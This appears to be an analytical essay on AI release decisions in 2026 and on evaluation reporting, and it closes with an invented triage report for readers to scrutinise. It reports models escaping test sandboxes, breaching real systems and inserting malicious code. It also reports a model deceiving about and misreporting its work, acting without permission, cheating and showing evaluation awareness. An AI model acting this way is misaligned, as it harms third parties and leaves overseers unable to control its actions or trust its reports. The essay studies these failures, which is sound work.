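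This is a sensible way to handle a threshold that nobody can measure well, because the company did the required work whether or not the model had crossed it. It also put little burden on the company, since a report does not block any customers. The report's value depends on whether its argument is sound and whether anyone acts on the weaknesses it exposes. Anthropic published it only after the launch, so outsiders could not have influenced the release. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version dated February 11, and Anthropic had a revised version ready by March 3.

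thezvi thought it was right to release Opus 4.6 but that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next model. Later evidence gave some support to this worry. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report had to say about automated research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and treated a survey of Anthropic's staff as weak evidence. Anthropic then planned changes to the text.

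Anthropic also missed an incident in its own testing in January 2026, when an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real system during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. By July, Anthropic had found three similar incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed the January incident, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

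The people who approved Opus 4.6 therefore did not know that an early version had broken into a real system the month before. Had they known, they might still have released it, since information available to the model suggested that its target was simulated, but they would have had a real case to examine alongside the artificial tests.

### Claude Mythos Preview: well aligned and restricted anyway

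When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model had the company's best alignment results to date. It was also so good at hacking that Anthropic restricted it to a limited set of partners who would use it for cyberdefence. Good alignment results could not remove the concern about hacking, because a model that faithfully does what its user wants is dangerous if the user is a criminal.

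Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for its earlier models, even though the company's monitoring had improved since Opus 4.6. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, so the risk can rise even if misbehaviour becomes rarer.

Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing the model. It did not consider them a significant danger at this level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. In what appears to be the earlier of two versions of the risk report, Anthropic believed that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. In the other, it claimed only an achievable path to significant improvement on the alignment failures it had identified in Mythos Preview, a much narrower claim because it leaves out failures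 not yet found.

Amodei writes that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger cyber safeguards. He argues that releasing the model to everyone at once would have made more economic sense, and that the company probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. The delay let many companies secure their systems before such models became widely available. thezvi accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list, which includes this one, were costly. But he thinks that legitimate outside considerations forced several of them, in ways that are not always obvious to the public.

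Anthropic continued to offer restricted access after the June release, supplying Mythos 5 to selected cybersecurity customers. Amodei's account does not include how often the new safeguards stop an attack or how much legitimate work they block. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether June was the right time for the release, though they can see why Anthropic waited.

Good alignment results for one model are also limited evidence about the next. In July, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real software project during AISI's test. This shows why Anthropic could not treat strong alignment results as a substitute for the June safeguards. It is not evidence that those safeguards failed, because the test ran without cyber filters.

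### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld for its behaviour

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, had set a high standard on safety tests. After OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment over the summer and breached the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In the Codex simulation described earlier, Astra also received about half as many serious flags as Sol, though OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor.

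GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to follow in October, as part of ChatGPT and Codex. It wrote better and needed less help with long tasks, but according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued projects without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe.

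On September 28 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 gave up less often than earlier models. Customers would normally welcome that, but a model that keeps going despite every obstacle may also act without the permission it needs.

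Other events probably made the decision easier. On September 20 a different OpenAI model, still in training, had got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and testing of its most powerful models. Industry leaders, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called for slower development that month. Releasing a more deceptive model at that point could have damaged OpenAI's reputation, and customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it had no recent model on sale and a competitor was ahead, though none of this proves that safety was a pretext.

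OpenAI planned to study the causes of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems and reuse the model's base for further training and new GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The obvious way to check that release is to compare GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. OpenAI's public statements on the decision don't include GPT-6.1's failure rates or a figure for the standard it missed, so outsiders can't tell whether it was slightly or much worse than GPT-6, or how much of the problem OpenAI fixed. The best independent result for GPT-6.2 comes from Gray Swan, which found that it cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of 20 models. Cheating is related to exceeding scope and misreporting work, but not identical to them. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs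 of evaluation awareness than GPT-6, which makes its good scores harder to trust.

A perfect score on OpenAI's own scope test does not guarantee that a model will stay within scope in other tests. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score, with the failure rate falling from 48% to 0%, but in AISI's simulated hacking exercises it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for Sol. AISI's exercises differed from OpenAI's test, and Astra usually stated that they were fake. Still, OpenAI's result alone would have led readers to expect Astra to do this less often than Sol.

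### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of its models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model called Model 2. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents and had no plan to release Model 2.

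The rating comes from a chain of claims rather than a single test. The main ones in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are:

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Unknown misalignment that is severe and affects the model's behaviour everywhere | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations | Low |
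| Catastrophe from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment limited to some situations | Likely to be mitigated |
| Catastrophe from unknown misalignment that is pervasive | Somewhat likely to be mitigated |

Much depends on the third claim, because Anthropic is least confident that its safeguards would work if that claim were false. Anthropic cites four lines of evidence for it. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests. It considers such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with training designed to produce misalignment and on the way it trained these particular models.

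None of the four alone supports "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how well they combine. Suppose the chance of such misalignment starts at 20%, and each of two lines of evidence cuts the odds by a factor of five. If they are independent, the chance falls to 1%. If both would miss a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at about 5%. One way Anthropic says its assessment could be wrong is that the model may be more aware of being evaluated than Anthropic believes.

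The report also disclosed mistakes that weaken parts of the argument. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists several, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had also often exposed models' written reasoning to the grading process. This can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour.

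### METR agrees on the rating but not on the reasons

METR's first review of the August report came out on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

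METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it mainly credited the limits of the models' capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

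The reasons for a low rating matter because they determine how long it will last. Take two reviewers who both put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.5%:

| | Chance of serious misalignment | Chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who trusts the alignment evidence | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Reviewer who relies on limited capability | 20% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

If a stronger model raises the second chance to 50% for everyone, the first reviewer's estimate stays at 0.5%, but the second's rises to 10%. These are not Anthropic's or METR's numbers, but in this example, two parties agree about the current model and still disagree widely about the next one. If METR is right, Anthropic can't apply its "low" rating to a much more capable model without better evidence of alignment or stronger safeguards.

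### The dispute over research speed

METR's next reviews, on November 5, were about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had far more access this time, and studied internal data and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the rate at which capabilities improve. In the public risk report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the unpublished version.

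No estimate of research speed is precise enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning. METR also thought that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The public wording was defensible as a best estimate, but it omitted the doubt that Anthropic had expressed in private, which was the most useful information for judging whether the threshold still held.

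METR's measurement also doesn't establish whether progress has reached the policy's threshold of a twofold speedup. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main benchmark result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a factor of 2 is well inside it. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy described the threshold in terms of progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR compared recent progress with the period just before October 2025, so the two factors are not strictly comparable.

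A faster rate of progress also doesn't show what caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and its best guess was that most of the acceleration came from AI itself. It cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what they had reported with Mythos 5. These estimates came from interviews and informal polls, and people are poor judges of their own speed. Even if individual researchers were 12 times as productive, research progress could be only twice as fast, because some of the extra work may have little value and research also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time to run.

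METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months, but it changed its view during the assessment and may have missed some bottlenecks. It understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers had seen early signs that this could change.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but replied that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Days later, Anthropic said in a financial filing that it had met the threshold.

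Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defends this by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods, but a less convincing one for hiding the size of the effect. METR said that the redactions limited how well it could communicate its more detailed estimates.

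### What the decisions have in common

No single score decided the outcome in any of these cases. The developers were most willing to be cautious when they could choose something between full release and no release. Anthropic added filters to Opus 4, wrote an extra report for Opus 4.6 and gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. OpenAI had no equally simple remedy for GPT-6.1, because a filter that catches dangerous requests does little to stop a model from misreporting its own work.

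Important evidence also kept emerging after the decision. Anthropic found the January intrusion seven months late and took eleven months to turn on the weapons filters for contractors. A developer that treats approval as final would have no reason to look for such problems.

A developer can still use a model that it withholds from the public. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, Models 2 to 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's staff were using the company's unreleased models to speed up research. In the August report, Anthropic judged a catastrophe from outside use of its models unlikely compared with one from internal use. For that kind of risk, the decision to start using a model internally matters more than the decision to release it.

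Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. The companies chose most of the tests, interpreted the results and decided what to publish. Even METR's reviews depended on material that Anthropic supplied and could redact. AISI and Gray Swan ran their own tests but did not see the discussions that led to a release. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, including the Astra system card, later resigned in protest. In an essay quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson argues that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that rules won't fix this without a stronger safety culture.

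The cases are also a selective sample, because developers have much more reason to announce a launch they cancelled for safety than to describe a release their own staff opposed. The cases show that test results can delay or stop a release, but not how often developers release a model despite similar results.

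## What decision-makers need to be told and who checks it

Decision-makers who don't work for the developer have to rely on reports that can leave out important details, such as how often GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's tests. In 2026 several groups set out what an evaluation report should contain, and new laws now require some developers to publish some of that information.

### What a report should contain

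NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The draft is mainly for technical staff who run automated benchmarks, and its practices are voluntary. As of December 5, NIST's AI news page listed no final version, although it did list a newer draft on "uplift" studies, which measure how much AI helps people do a task.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has published advice for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Canada's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, covers what to report.

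Evaluation Cards (June 2026) is a reporting format with a public website that gathers existing results and flags what is missing. Reuel and colleagues based it on a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who use evaluations. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate format for short summaries.

| Question | NIST draft | NAAIMES guidance | Evaluation Cards |
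|---|---|---|---|
| What was tested? | The objective, and why the benchmark suits it | The quality measured, the intended use and the exact model version | The exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule behind a score |
| Under what conditions? | The test protocol and its settings | Prompts, settings and grading method, with a record of any tuning | A warning when basic settings are missing |
| With what uncertainty? | A statistical analysis of the sources of variation | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, and human checks of AI graders | A warning when reported scores differ by more than 5% |
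| Against what baseline? | A protocol that allows fair comparison between models | Human or AI results, where they suit the purpose | Results from other organisations |
| What would change the conclusion? | Qualified claims, item-level results and, where possible, transcripts | Limits on where the results apply, and conflicts of interest | A list of missing information and who reported the score |

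NAAIMES built its document on the NIST draft, and NIST (2026) says the network's preliminary consensus reflects many of the agency's own efforts. The overlap between the NIST and NAAIMES columns is therefore not independent confirmation.

Even the name of a benchmark can be too vague. One claim is that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a collection of maths problems. Reuel and colleagues trace that figure to Artificial Analysis, which reported it for the "advanced math" part of a smaller version called MATH-500. Someone who compared it with another model's score on the full collection would be comparing results from different tests.

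NAAIMES divides test conditions into how a model produces its answers and how testers mark them. Testers should always mark every model the same way, but prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, as with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. Testers who adjust a prompt repeatedly should record each change and its effect, so readers can tell whether a score came from the first prompt or the best of twenty.

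A reader needs a baseline to interpret a score, because 10% on a very hard test could be good or poor depending on how people or other models do on it.

The guidance is weakest on what would change the conclusion. NAAIMES's document does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and studies of people using AI, which provide much of the evidence in a release decision. A decision-maker therefore has to ask the developer which result would have changed its decision.

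Evaluators also have good reasons to withhold some details. ISED suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. A working jailbreak should go to the developer, which can fix it, while the public gets a general description. But a company could cite safety to hide an embarrassing result, so readers should ask who outside the company has seen the withheld material.

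### Objections to the NIST draft

Eighteen civil-rights and civil-society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), objected that evaluators could follow NIST's draft guidance carefully and still miss discrimination. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes how the alliance used the draft to test whether language models that recommend homes to buyers steered people to different areas by race. The most important decisions came at the start, when evaluators chose what to measure, and the draft gave them no explicit guidance on civil rights.

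The groups want evaluators in areas such as housing, employment and healthcare to test for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means a model gives different answers when only a protected characteristic, such as race, changes. Disparate impact means outcomes are worse for one group even if the model treats identical cases alike. A triage model could pass a test for disparate treatment and still do worse for patients whose symptoms are less common in its training data.

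The letter also calls for results by group, monitoring after deployment, and advice on what to do when a test finds harm. In the housing test, automated scoring missed invented facts and faulty prompts that people found when they read the raw data. The alliance warned that a developer can retire the model used as a grader, which would break any monitoring that depends on it.

Some of these requests go beyond a document about automated benchmarks, and NIST plans guidance on other kinds of evaluation. The main objection still applies, because the draft's own procedure begins with choosing an objective. The letter gives no figures from the housing test, so it doesn't show how often the models steered buyers.

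Researchers at Princeton University objected that NIST's draft concentrates on capability, and said it should treat reliability as a separate objective. They also want NIST to require transcripts for any judgment of an agent's safety. In transcripts from a customer service benchmark, they found that the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which accuracy scores alone would not have revealed. A company that plans to let an agent pay refunds should therefore ask for transcripts, or at least a count of each kind of error.

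### How complete published results are

Reuel and colleagues measured how much information accompanies individual evaluation results. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule, 96.5% were reported without at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum answer length was missing in 95.6% and the temperature in 93.9%. Results for agents never included the test plan or the limits on the run.

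Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outside evaluators did. Across the 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had reported results, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, and the outside evaluators' entries contained an average of 16.6%.

Benchmark documentation was also thin. The median benchmark had 3 of the 28 recommended fields filled in (10.7%). But this figure partly reflects how the researchers collected their data. Much of the information comes from automatically generated benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore probably had no card, though its designers may have documented it well elsewhere. Similarly, the database may be missing settings that developers mention only in the text of a system card.

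The audit is therefore good evidence that the settings behind a score are hard to find, but weaker evidence that developers never published them. A buyer with little time is in much the same position either way. The Evaluation Cards website describes some gaps in plain language, for example with a notice that nobody has documented how testers prompted the model, but it gives no grades or pass marks.

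The warning about scores that differ by more than 5% also needs care, because it doesn't account for random variation. In the repeated SWE-bench Verified runs described earlier, identical set-ups produced scores up to 6 points apart.

A long report can still lack basic details. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 published model cards, puts the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words. A hospital that needs to know how many patients a test included, or which software it used, should ask for those facts instead of assuming the report includes them.

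### Who checks the developer's account

Developers know their models best and also gain the most from a favourable report. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group that created Evaluation Cards, advises policymakers to treat a company's safety score as "a claim, not an audited fact".

Outside reviewers can test that claim, but what they can check depends on their access:

| Access | What a reviewer can check | Example |
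|---|---|---|
| The public product | How it behaves for ordinary users | The test of chatbots on voting questions |
| A model without its safeguards | What it could do if they failed | AISI's hacking exercises |
| Records of an incident, and the ability to replay it | What affected the model's behaviour | AISI's study of Mythos 5 |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the developer's argument fits its private evidence | METR's reviews of Anthropic |

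"Independently tested" could refer to any of these rows. A reviewer who used only the public product can't confirm that the developer has disclosed every incident, and one who read internal documents but ran no tests can't confirm the scores.

The deepest access usually comes with conditions, such as Anthropic's right to redact METR's findings. Reviewers may also hesitate to criticise a company that can refuse them access next time. ISED advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. Readers should also ask who paid for the review, who could change or block it, and whether the redactions removed or altered the reviewers' conclusions.

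Time also limits what reviewers can find. A five-day test has room for only three consecutive runs as long as Mythos 5's 34-hour attack. Running many copies at once would give more results but leave little time to study what happened, improve the test and try again. A short test with no failures is therefore weak evidence that a model won't fail on jobs that last for days.

In the United States, the government can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. According to Edwards, NIST's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The centre now has a new name, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it still works through voluntary agreements with developers.

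Buyers can secure some access by contract. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a draft clause for US government contracts that would give agencies the right to test AI systems for bias, truthfulness and safety. A hospital could ask for a similar right that includes retesting after an update.

Organisations with suitable data may also be able to get an outside test instead of building one themselves. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that data owners can submit test sets and receive leading models' results on them. NIST keeps the data away from the models' developers. The programme began in July 2026 with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet offer a ready-made test of triage.

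People inside a company can see things that outside reviewers cannot. David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports on 12 major launches before resigning in October 2026. In an essay quoted by thezvi, he wrote that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

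OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports its reply. But that doesn't answer Robinson's point about expertise, which Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called "substantial and correct". The criticism is about how carefully OpenAI works, not about false figures in its reports. It is a reason to ask who challenged a safety report before a launch, and whether those people could delay the launch.

### What the law requires in December 2026

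Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. According to NAAIMES, the chapter's third appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test itself is sound), external validity (the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility.

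The main duties in the three US state laws fall on large developers of frontier models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the California and New York laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster explains the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rules | Duties to publish or report | Outside checks | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | The European Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
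| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Safety framework, a report with each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days | No required audit, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | No approval needed |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | No required annual audit | No approval needed |
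| Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No approval needed |

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can fine companies that don't comply, but companies don't need its approval before releasing a model. Much of what they send to the AI Office stays confidential, because the code requires public summaries only when they help to assess or reduce the risks. A regulator may therefore have much better evidence than a buyer.

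The state laws rely mainly on publicity and fines. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Damage to a company's reputation may matter more, but only if someone reads the published framework and notices that the company broke it. The Illinois audits should help detect such violations once the audits begin, but an auditor's finding that a company failed to follow its own framework would not itself require the company to withhold a model.

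These rules bind developers and were not written to help a hospital judge whether a product suits its patients. A developer could comply with all of them and still sell a triage tool that works badly for children.

### Reading a report on a triage assistant

The following report is invented, as are the company and all the figures.

> **INVENTED EXAMPLE: Northgate Triage Assistant 2.1, evaluation summary**
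>
> 1. The assistant helps emergency nurses sort arriving patients into five levels of urgency.
> 2. It chose the correct level in 92% of 1,000 past cases (95% confidence interval: 90.3% to 93.7%).
> 3. The cases came from the complete records of two hospitals and included adults and children.
> 4. The previous version scored 88% on the same cases.
> 5. The assistant never placed a patient who needed immediate care in the lowest level.
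> 6. Performance was similar across patient groups.
> 7. Our staff ran the test through our developer interface with default settings. An AI grader marked the answers.
> 8. An independent university team reviewed our methods.
> 9. These results show that the assistant is safe for use in emergency departments.

The hospital can accept line 1 as a description of the intended use. It should ask whether nurses see the assistant's suggestion before they make their own judgement, and whether the software reorders the queue by itself. If the software does reorder the queue, the product is more autonomous than line 1 suggests, and the hospital should not switch that feature on without separate evidence.

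The interval in line 2 is correct for 1,000 independent cases. The hospital needs to know who decided which level was "correct". If the company used the levels that nurses originally gave, the score measures agreement with those nurses, including their mistakes, and can't show that the assistant is better than they are. A panel of doctors who knew what happened to each patient would be a stronger standard. The hospital should also ask how many of the 80 errors rated patients as less urgent than they were, because seeing 70 patients too late could make the tool unacceptable, while seeing 70 too early would be a nuisance.

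The most serious problem may be in line 3. "Complete records" could include blood tests and doctors' notes from after triage, which a nurse at the door would not have. If so, the hospital should disregard the 92% and ask for a new test that uses only the information available on arrival. Even with the right information, the interval doesn't cover differences between hospitals, because two hospitals are too few to measure them.

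The comparison in line 4 supports choosing version 2.1 over its predecessor, at least on these cases, but not replacing current practice. The hospital should ask how nurses did on the same cases, judged by the same standard. If they got 94% right, adoption would have to be justified by something else, such as speed, and by evidence that nurses and the assistant do better together.

Line 5 is less reassuring than it sounds because it omits the number of patients who needed immediate care. If 60 of the 1,000 did, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% for the share sent to the back of the queue. At a hospital with 2,000 such patients a year, that could be up to 100 people. The line also leaves out patients placed one, two or three levels too low. If the assistant did that to 6 of the 60, the rate would be 10%, with an interval from about 5% to 20%. A hospital whose nurses make that mistake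 with 2% of such patients should not adopt the assistant.

Line 6 should give figures instead of saying "similar". Suppose the test included 50 children and the assistant was right about 40 of them. It could still score 92% overall if it was right about 880 of the 950 adults. Its score for children would be 80%, with an interval from about 67% to 89%, which is entirely below the hospital's 90% requirement. That result would limit any use to adults. The hospital should also ask for results by language, sex and ethnicity, and for a test that changes only these details. If the company never recorded these details, nobody can support the claim in line 6.

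The hospital can accept line 7 as an honest statement of who ran the test, but it also needs the exact model version, the instructions and the software. If the hospital's product uses a different version, the company should repeat the test. The use of an AI grader is odd, because a program can compare one of five levels with the answer key. Perhaps the assistant writes free text and the grader decides which level the text matches. In that case, clinicians should check a sample of the grader's marks, including every case where a mistake would hide a dangerous delay. If they find several mistakes, the company has to mark the test again before anyone relies on lines 2 and 5.

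Line 8 shows only that someone outside the company looked at the methods. The hospital should ask for the full review and find out whether the outside team saw the individual results or ran the assistant themselves, and whether the company paid for the review or could edit it. A review that confirmed the results on fresh cases would strengthen the evidence considerably. If the company refuses to share the review, the hospital should treat the results as unreviewed.

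The hospital should reject line 9 as written. The test did not include nurses using the assistant, and it came from two hospitals that may differ from this one. Good answers on lines 2 to 7 would support the narrower claim that the assistant is ready for a supervised trial with adult patients. In the trial's first stage, nurses would not see its suggestions. The hospital should write down in advance how many urgent patients placed too low would end the trial, and who has the authority to end it.
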